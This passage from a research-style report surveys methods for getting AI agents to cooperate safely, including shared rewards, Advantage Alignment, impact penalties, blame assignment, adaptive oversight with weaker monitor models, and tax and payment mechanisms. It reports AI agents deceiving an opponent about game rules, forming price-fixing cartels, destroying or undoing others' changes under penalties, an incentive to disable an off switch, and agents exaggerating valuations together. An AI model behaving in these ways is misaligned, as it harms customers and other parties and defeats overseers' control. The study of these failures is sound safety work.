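times the lowest possible total. That is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 when w is 0.5, and 3 for agents that count everyone's costs equally. The two drivers would reach the limit of 3 if their private lanes took 20 minutes instead of 15.

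This result concerns worst cases. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, explain that concern for others makes more arrangements stable, both good and bad. They show that the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2 / (1 + w) times the lowest possible total cost, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as w, the level of concern for others, rises from 0 to 1. In simpler games where every agent picks one resource from the same list, greater concern improves even the worst equilibrium. For training, this means that the starting point matters. The two drivers could escape the bad equilibrium if they tried switching together, but not if each experimented alone while the other stayed put.

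### One selfish agent among three that share

In the resource game results so far, all four agents had the same kind of reward. Suppose instead that three of them have a fully shared reward and the fourth is rewarded only for its own earnings.

If all four start at 12.5 units, the selfish agent does best by raising its take to 31.25. The total is then too high for the group, so the other three cut their combined take from 37.5 to 18.75. The selfish agent responds by taking 40.6, and the others cut to a combined 9.4. This continues until the selfish agent takes all 50 units and earns 2,500, while the other three take and earn nothing. The difference reward leads to the same result because it gives the three agents the same reasons to cut back.

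The group's welfare is still 2,500, the highest possible, so someone who monitored only the total would think the training had worked perfectly. Partial concern for others reduces the damage but does not prevent it. Three agents that give others' earnings half the weight of their own take 9.1 units each and earn about 331 each, while the selfish agent takes 36.4 and earns about 1,322. The three would have earned 400 each if all four had been selfish. An owner who cannot tell how other people's agents were trained therefore has a good reason not to train an agent this way.

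### Training agents to respond in kind

Opponent shaping is an attempt to get cooperation without this weakness. An agent trained this way takes into account that its actions affect what the others learn to do, which an agent in ordinary independent learning does not. An early method, LOLA, calculated the effect of an agent's behaviour on its opponent's next learning step, and its agents learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. But the computation it required grew with the square of the model's size, which ruled it out for large language models.

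Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better the agent does after it than it would do on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. For agent 1 at time t, Advantage Alignment instead uses

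A¹(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of A¹ over earlier steps] × A²(t),

where A¹ and A² are the advantages for the two agents, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose an action costs agent 1 one point and gains agent 2 three, and take β and γ as 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the action scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training makes it more likely. If they add up to −2, it scores −7, so training makes it less likely. An agent thus learns to help its partner when things have been going well for it, and to stop helping when they have not.

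Piche and colleagues tested this in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends the other one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten between them, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time by honestly revealing their hands and letting the one with the winning hand take all the coins.

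Ordinary training produced greedy agents with every model the researchers tried. In Trust-and-Split, these agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. The table compares them with agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and with agents trained with Advantage Alignment. All the agents in the table are versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model.

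| First agent | Second agent | First earns per round | Second earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Much as in the resource game, agents with a shared reward did almost perfectly together but badly against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against greedy agents, earning nearly as much against them as another greedy agent would have. They also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators.

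The researchers then trained new agents only to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share, although the trained agent doesn't need them. All the games had only two players, whereas in the resource game, an agent that takes more units to punish one greedy neighbour also lowers the earnings of the two that did nothing wrong.

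### Practice that taught agents to expect betrayal

Agents might also learn to cooperate by practising on simple games before harder ones. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with groups of four language models. The final test was a ten-round public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared out, and can pay to punish one another. Some groups first played two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a short public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 summarised the strategic lessons, and the researchers added the summary to the agents' prompts. The models' weights did not change, so this was not training in the usual sense.

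Groups that went straight to the final game earned 211.7 tokens on average, while those that completed the whole course earned 153.6, or 27.4 per cent less. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", groups that had played the same games earned 251.1. So the harm came from the lessons, not the games. Defecting had been the sensible choice in the short early games, and the agents carried that conclusion into a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. Madmoun and Lahlou found this pessimism about cooperation in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from groups that took the full course, and in less than 5 per cent with neutral advice. They did not try a course that began with games in which cooperation succeeds.

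Another of their experiments shows why a training objective should measure the group's outcome and not how cooperative the agents seem. Letting agents send messages in the public goods game raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of what they could give, but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

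### Subtracting several kinds of harm

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, keep the agent's own payoff as its main goal and subtract three penalties:

payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × externality.

Exploitability is how much hostile opponents earn against the agent beyond a fair payoff. Collusion is how often the agent joins a willing partner in harmful coordination. Externality is a measure of wider harm that varies by game, such as lost welfare in a prisoner's dilemma or failed deals in a negotiation. The λs set the size of each penalty. The penalties are separate because an equilibrium can itself be harmful, as when a cartel is stable.

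Arumugam and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, on five kinds of two-player game, with mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's exploitability fell from 5.0 to 1.25, but its externality score worsened from 0.146 to 0.261. Gemma hardly changed. In auctions, Gemma's externality score improved from 0.38 to 0.21, but it reached 0.21 after a first stage of training on examples, before the penalties were added. Gemma's best result was in a negotiation game, where its overall safety score rose from −0.32 to 2.19, the highest in the study. That score includes the agent's own payoff, which rose by 81 per cent, while its exploitability rose slightly. The main results do not report collusion separately, so they do not show whether the collusion penalty worked.

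It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The training method compares several runs of the same game and favours the actions in runs that did better than average. If two runs earn 3 and 5, the second beats the average by 1. If both lose 2 points as a penalty, the second still beats the average by 1, so the penalty doesn't change what the agent learns. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they solved it by calculating exploitability separately for each run. But the algorithm they set out subtracts the same combined penalty from every run, which would also cancel out. For any outcome-level objective trained in this way, the measure of harm has to differ between runs if agents are to learn which of their actions caused the harm.

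### Choosing what would be best if everyone chose it

An agent can also choose the action that would have the best result if every agent took it. This is called universalising, and it resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to follow a rule. In the resource game, a universalising agent picks x = 12.5, which maximises x × (100 − 4x). This calculation requires the number of agents, but not information about what the others are doing.

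Universalising reaches the optimum with an equal split, which a shared reward does not guarantee. It also copes better with a selfish agent, because a universalising agent does not take less to accommodate one. The table compares outcomes in the resource game for three agents with each kind of reward.

| Reward of three agents | Welfare if the fourth has the same reward | Each of the three earns if the fourth is selfish | The selfish agent earns |
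|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| Half weight on others | 2,367 | 331 | 1,322 |
| Shared or difference reward | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Universalising | 2,500 | 391 | 977 |

The three universalising agents earn only slightly less than agents in a group of four selfish ones, but the selfish agent in their group still earns far more than they do.

Universalising, or asking "what if everyone did that?", suits copies of one model especially well. People who ask this question usually know that not everyone will act the same way, but exact copies in the same situation probably will, as when the agents in Anthropic's experiment all defected at once.

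The test has to apply to policies as well as single actions. In the game with two identical roads, neither road passes, because every driver needs 100 minutes if all 50 choose the same one. If each driver instead picks a road independently and with equal probability, the average trip takes about 61 minutes. The meaning of "doing the same" is less clear for agents with different roles, such as a planner and its workers.

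Lu and colleagues trained a language model to universalise in part. They used a formula by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull:

(1 − κ) × (own payoff given the others' likely choices) + κ × (own payoff if the others chose the same).

The researchers set κ to 0.5, calculated the best choices in 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked solutions to produce what they called the moral agent. They trained a second version, the rational agent, on solutions that maximised only its own payoff.

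They then placed pairs of identical agents in the market Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The instructions were the two versions Fish and colleagues wrote, one about protecting profit and the other about experimenting and undercutting. The table shows the average price over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

| Agents | Instructions to protect profit | Instructions that mention undercutting |
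|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both sets of instructions. Each average comes from only three runs, but a bigger problem is that the formula predicts high prices. A seller that asks which price would earn it the most if its rival charged the same will arrive at the monopoly price. With κ at 0.5, two such sellers in a single round of this market would each charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price. Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with universalising, but the formula doesn't include customers' interests. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples from one game can change how a model behaves in another, but not that the model learned to universalise. A model that had learned to do so properly might have charged more.

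### Whose outcome counts

Every reward in this section has the same problem, because it leaves out everyone except the agents. Apt and Schäfer extend their analysis from shared resources to competing sellers and find that the two games have almost the same form. Their "social optimum" adds up only the sellers' profits, so its price is higher than the equilibrium price.

When the four agents are firms, a fully shared reward leads them to restrict their sales like a cartel, which costs their customers more than it earns the firms. Advantage Alignment could also produce a cartel, because it trains agents to reward a partner that helps them and to stop helping one that doesn't. A seller helps its rival by keeping its price high and hurts it by undercutting, so the training would favour the same pattern of reward and retaliation that kept prices high in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

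Outsiders can lose even when they are in the same position as the agents that cooperate. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research on traffic in networks where some users form coalitions to minimise their combined delay. The total delay for all users can then be greater than if each had acted alone.

The obvious correction is to include customers in the reward. Suppose the four firms' agents share a reward equal to their combined profit plus a fraction v of their customers' gain. They then sell 100 / (2 − v) units in total. With v = 0 they sell 50, the cartel's output, and with v = 0.75 they sell 80, the same as four selfish firms. If v is below 0.75, training the agents to cooperate therefore does more harm than leaving them selfish. With v = 1 they sell 100 units at a price of zero, which is best for firms and customers taken together but earns the firms nothing, so a firm that trains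 its own pricing agent has no reason to choose that reward.

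## Penalising agents for their side effects

Outcome-level objectives protect only the people whose outcomes the developer thought to include. An impact penalty is meant to protect others too, by reducing an agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires, whoever the change affects. With a good enough penalty, a robot would learn not to break a vase while crossing a room, even if its developer had never thought about vases.

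Researchers designed most of these penalties for one agent acting alone. When several agents act, the penalties can miss harm that the agents cause together, or give each agent a reason to obstruct the others.

### How an impact penalty works

Most impact penalties have the same form. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − weight × d(current state, baseline state),

where a state is a full description of the world at one moment. The baseline state is what the world would have been like otherwise, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and the weight sets how much deviation costs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the weight with two tasks. It should be high enough that a robot walks around a vase instead of saving a moment by knocking it over, but low enough that an agent making an omelette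 still breaks the eggs.

The deviation could simply measure whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But an agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so it would pay nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many options the agent has lost:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

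Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states. R(s, y) is how easily the agent can get from s to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y. In the simplest version, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach.

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are 40 possible states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, and the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only ten, and the deviation is 0.75.

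Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i from now on if it took action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

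R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. The division expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The other goals can be random ones that nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, and as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. An action such as wedging a crate into a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so even a random set will usually include some that it affects. The full version of the method, which had a perfect model of its environment, worked as intended in all five worlds.

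The baseline is harder to choose. The simplest is the agent's starting state. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Using the inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In one test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

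Turner and colleagues instead use a stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing at this step only. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, but it may also have no reason to prevent delayed damage from its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door.

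### Why the penalties miss joint harm

In the resource game, an agent that takes x units lowers the value of every unit by x, no matter how much the others take. An impact penalty on this change is therefore a fixed penalty for each unit the agent takes.

Suppose a developer sets the charge by testing one agent alone. With no charge, the agent takes 50 units and welfare is 2,500. With a charge of 5 per unit, it takes 47.5 units and welfare falls only to 2,494. The developer might accept that small drop, raise the charge no further and deploy four copies. The table shows what would happen at this charge and others. Its welfare figures exclude the penalty itself.

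| Charge per unit | Welfare with one agent | Units taken by each of four agents | Welfare with four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 2,494 | 19 | 1,824 |
| 10 | 2,475 | 18 | 2,016 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 16 | 2,304 |

At a charge of 5, the four agents take 19 units each and still lose more than a quarter of what the resource could have yielded. Raising the charge helps only when several agents share the resource. The test on one agent gives the developer no reason to raise it, because every increase makes that agent do worse.

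The problem grows with the number of agents, because each agent's effect gets smaller. With 99 agents and no penalty, each agent takes one unit. A penalty of 5 reduces this to 0.95 units, and the group still loses 78 per cent of the possible welfare.

The division in attainable utility preservation helps somewhat. Suppose the only other goal is to sell one unit of the resource, and the developer again sets the weight so that a lone agent's penalty is 5 per unit. When three other agents have already lowered the value of a unit, the same change is a larger share of the remaining value, so the penalty rises to about 10.8 per unit. The four agents then take about 17.8 units each, and welfare is about 2,040.

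No penalty weight would help, however, when the baseline already contains the harm. Suppose four agents each take 20 units from a fishing ground that never recovers if the total catch exceeds 55. If any one of them had caught nothing, the other three would still have caught 60 and destroyed it. The collapse is therefore part of every agent's inaction baseline, and no agent is penalised for it. If the limit were 70 units, any one agent could have prevented the collapse by catching nothing, and each would be penalised for it in full.

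This is the same problem as Parfit's two gunmen, and it follows from a deliberate choice. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they do not count these as side effects because the agent did not cause them. That is reasonable for a single agent in a world that changes by itself. But if the world also contains three copies of the agent, the same reasoning implies that none of the four caused the harm they produce together, so none is penalised.

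The formulas also don't represent other agents separately. Each agent calculates its effect as if the others' behaviour were part of the rules by which the environment changes. In a survey of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) found that existing work had studied only the side effects of a single agent's actions. They listed side effects from groups of agents as an open question, and noted that people might report a harm caused by a joint action without knowing which agent to correct.

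### Agents that resist change

A developer could use the starting state as the baseline, so that the baseline doesn't include the other agents' actions. The collapse of the fishing ground would then count against all four agents. But each agent would also have a reason to prevent changes that it should not interfere with.

Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a sushi restaurant in a grid world. A conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Agents with a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Agents with an inaction or stepwise baseline left it alone.

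In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found the same fault in a much more complicated setting. Their test uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. In one task, the agent had to remove unwanted live cells from a board that also held fixed patterns and "spawners", which keep creating new live cells at random. The agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results on scales from 0 to 1. The measure of disruption to spawned patterns is about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone.

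| Penalty weight | Task completed | Disruption of fixed patterns | Disruption of spawned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agents left the spawned patterns almost untouched. With a penalty weight of 0.5, they disrupted nearly all of the spawned patterns and did only slightly less damage to the fixed ones. Wainwright and Eckersley report that a penalised agent would destroy a spawner rather than let it create new patterns. The disruption stopped only at a weight of 1.5, when the agents did almost nothing.

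SafeLife 1.0 has no other agents, so this is evidence about resistance to natural change. But a penalty measured from the starting state is the same whoever or whatever caused the change, so an agent trained this way in a shared codebase would have the same reason to undo a colleague's work as to remove a spawner's new cells.

### Dividing the blame for a joint harm

A developer could first measure the harm that agents cause together and then divide the responsibility among them, instead of adding up each agent's separate effects. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for robots that cause little or no harm alone. In its example, warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no problem, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

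The method has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the harm that these policies cause together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, a second program divides it among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot works out a new policy that puts its task first and its share of the penalty second.

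Robot i's blame, B_i, depends on how much of the harm it could have prevented:

b_i = ½ × [P_max + ε + (P − P_i)]

B_i = P × b_i / (sum of b over all robots).

P is the current joint penalty and P_max is the highest possible one. P_i is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved by changing what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, while everything else stayed the same. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

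Suppose robots A and B carry large shelves through the corridor and C carries a small one. The penalty is 10 and the highest possible penalty is 20. If either A or B had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been 4, but C could not have lowered the penalty below 10. Then b is 13 for A, 13 for B and 10 for C, so A and B each get 3.6 points of blame and C gets 2.8.

C's share is large for a robot that could not have helped. Because every b lies between half of P_max and P_max, no robot can receive more than about twice as much blame as another. An advantage of the same feature is that the formula always assigns the whole penalty. In the fishing ground that collapses at 55 units, difference rewards would penalise nobody for the collapse, whereas this formula would assign each of the four agents a quarter of the penalty. But a fifth agent that caught nothing would have received as much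 blame as each of the other four.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method on two small wheeled robots that made deliveries in a room. The task represented underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral. Several robots passing close to the coral at once can damage it. The room's layout made some harm unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in a harmful state.

| Method | Harmful states |
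|---|---|
| No treatment | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| Considerate rewards | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment | 10.3% |

Considerate rewards combine a selfish part, based on the agent's own task, with a caring part. In the version that Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted for this test, the caring part reflects the share of the joint penalty that falls on the other robots. They think this version did worse than no treatment because, with only two robots, each faced a lower penalty and took less care. The small improvement from difference rewards is well within the variation between runs.

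The improvement from blame assignment is much larger than that variation. However, the robots used an enhanced version that had learned to predict penalties in situations it had not yet met, so the blame formula may not explain all of the improvement. In simulations of a seabed, a kitchen and a warehouse, the basic version also did better than difference rewards and considerate rewards. Only half of the robots in those simulations changed their policies, starting with those with the most blame.

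The method assumes that the monitor already knows which joint states are harmful and how harmful they are, either from its designers or from human feedback. It therefore loses the main advantage of an impact penalty, which was to protect things nobody thought to list. The method also assumes that agents will cooperate by accepting their share of the blame and changing their behaviour, which a competitor's pricing agent would have no reason to do.

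The resource game breaks two further assumptions. The method requires that each robot's success at its task not depend on the others, but an agent's earnings in the game depend on the total that all four take. The method also protects performance on the task before it reduces harm. In the resource game, the task itself causes the harm, so agents that gave up none of their own earnings would keep taking 20 units each.

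### Adjusting the weight to the results

Even a well-designed penalty needs the right weight. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that the range of useful weights can be very small. A developer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In the SafeLife task with spawners, this would happen between weights of 1.5 and 1.0.

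Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent is in use. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent scores each possible action for usefulness, and several overseers, which can be weaker models, score the same actions for safety or other qualities. The penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, with the overseers' scores in place of the other goals:

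penalty(a) = Σ over overseers i of |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|,

where q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the user is willing to accept and η is the step size. If both are 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level on average when one action in ten does harm.

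Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss after T actions is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1] / T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always picks the default action. With α and η at 0.1, λ₀ at 0 and λ_safe at 1, this limit is 21 per cent after 100 actions and about 11 per cent after 1,000. It holds however the situations change, provided that the default action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

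The researchers tested the method in two text adventure games, where some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The loss counted only violations that the player could have avoided by choosing another action.

| Target | Violations, first game | Reward, first game | Violations, second game | Reward, second game |
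|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets or below them. At a target of 15 per cent, caution did not reduce the reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and decided which actions counted as violations, so the results depend partly on its judgement. Violation rates also followed the targets in a coding test in which weaker models reviewed a stronger model's work.

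An adjustable weight is most useful when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable weight with a fixed one in a grid world where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. Both agents harmed wildlife on about 23 per cent of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, while the other earned 62. In sample runs, it did less harm than the fixed-weight agent in summer and more in winter, when it was less cautious and explored almost twice as many squares.

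"Collective" in the method's name refers to the overseers, and only one agent acts. Overman and Bayati did not test the method on groups, but suppose it were applied to the resource game, with a loss of 1 whenever the four agents together take more than 50 units and a single adjustable charge for all of them. The charge would rise from 5 per unit until the total fell to about 50, which happens at a charge of 37.5 per unit, and nobody would need to know the number of agents in advance.

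The method would fail if only one agent had an adjustable charge and the other three were selfish. The total would stay above 50, so the agent's charge would keep rising. Once it passed 25 per unit, the agent would take nothing. The other three would each take 25 units and earn 625, so the total would still be 75. The proof does not cover this case, because the agent's default action no longer prevents the loss. To bring the total down to 50, the charge would have to apply to the other agents too, and someone would have to measure what all four took.

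## Changing what it pays agents to do

Charging only one of the four agents mostly benefits the other three, whereas charging all four changes the game itself. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such changes. The designer sets rules or payments that make a good outcome an equilibrium even if the agents stay as selfish as before, so nobody has to retrain them.

### A tax on each unit

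Suppose each agent in the resource game pays a tax of t on every unit it takes. Agent i then earns

x_i × (100 − X − t).

By the same steps as before, x = 100 − 4x − t at equilibrium, so x = (100 − t) / 5. A tax of 37.5 therefore brings each agent to 12.5 units, and welfare reaches 2,500.

The taker now pays a tax equal to the harm an extra unit does to the others when all four take 12.5. Economists call this a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the usual example.

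With n agents, the best tax is 50 − 50/n. The table shows what happens if the designer sets the tax for four agents and the number of agents then changes. It also includes the cap of 12.5 units discussed earlier.

| Number of agents | Best tax | Welfare with a tax of 37.5 | Welfare with a cap of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,148 | 1,094 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,431 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
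| 8 | 43.75 | 2,469 | 988 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 2,359 | 99 |

An outdated tax does much less damage than an outdated cap. Each new agent lowers the value of a unit, and because every agent still pays the tax, each one takes less. The cap has no effect once each agent would take less than 12.5 units without it.

The tax takes most of what the agents earn. Each pays about 469 of its 625 and keeps 156, less than the 400 it earned with no tax. The designer can return the money, but splitting it equally would weaken the tax, because each agent would get back a quarter of what it paid. The agents would then take 14.4 units each. Dividing each agent's payment among the other three avoids this. An agent can't affect what it receives, so it still takes 12.5 units, and it ends up with the full 625.

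### Finding out what agents want

To set this tax, the designer must know how much each agent takes, roughly how many agents there are, and how the value of a unit falls as use rises. Often only the agents know what something is worth to them, and they may have reason to lie about it.

Suppose agents A, B and C share a computing cluster, and its operator is considering moving the nightly maintenance to another time. The move would be worth 3 to A, 3 to B and −10 to C. The total is −4, so the operator should not make the move. But if the operator just asks each agent what the move is worth to it, A can claim 20 and get the maintenance moved without paying anything.

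Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, remove this temptation. The operator picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

(the most the others could have had without it) − (what the others get from the chosen option).

If everyone is honest, the maintenance stays where it is. Without C, the operator would have moved it, and A and B would have gained a total of 6, so C pays 6 to avoid a loss of 10. If only A exaggerates, reporting a value of 20, the operator moves the maintenance, and A must pay 7, the net loss to B and C, for a move worth 3 to A. After the payment, an agent is left with the total value to everyone minus an amount it cannot influence. It therefore does best when the operator chooses the best option for the whole group, and an honest report helps the operator do that.

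The payments do not protect against agents that lie together. If A and B both report 20, the operator would move the maintenance even without one of their reports, so neither pays anything. C loses 10, and neither A nor B would gain by reporting truthfully instead. Agents that run on the same model could plausibly exaggerate in the same way without communicating.

The payments can also be very high. If the operator used them in allocating 12.5 units to each of the four agents in the resource game, each agent would pay all 625 that it earned, because the other three could have made full use of the resource without it.

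The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes several ways economists have extended the approach, including mechanisms for agents whose values change over time and an auction in which language models bid for influence over the next word or word fragment of a shared text. But *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that methods for designing mechanisms by computer mostly assume explicit values, a finite list of actions and a fairly stable setting. An agent that writes code or negotiates in ordinary language rarely fits those assumptions.

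### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Agents can sometimes hold one another to a good outcome without a designer having to set a penalty for the harm. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of mechanism that make this possible. One of its games is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

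Repetition lets players respond to earlier moves. Suppose there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. If both keep cooperating, each gets 2 points a round, for an average total of 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 points. A player that defects now gets 3 points, then 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 7. Cooperating gives at least as many points on average as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least half.

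Reputation extends this to players who meet a new partner each round. Players start in good standing and lose it if they defect against a partner in good standing. They cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest, so a defector again expects 7 points instead of 10. To apply this rule, a player has to know whether its partner has defected and whether the victim was in good standing at the time, which depends on the victim's own record.

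A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it. It announces its plan in advance. In this game, it would cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. The table shows a player's score for each choice.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
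| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never scores less than defecting, and it scores more if the other player also delegates.

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between players. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes an example in which a defector gives the other player 1.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out. If only one defects, the defector scores 1.5 instead of 3, and the other player scores 1.5 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, scoring 2 rather than 1.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects.

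The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that when every player can commit to payments without the others' consent, players may use them to manipulate one another. According to Tewolde and colleagues, such one-sided promises do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

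Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. But the bad equilibrium remains, because if everyone expects the others to defect and reject every contract, no player gains by acting differently.

### How language models used the mechanisms

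Tewolde and colleagues then tested which mechanisms work in practice, using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination.

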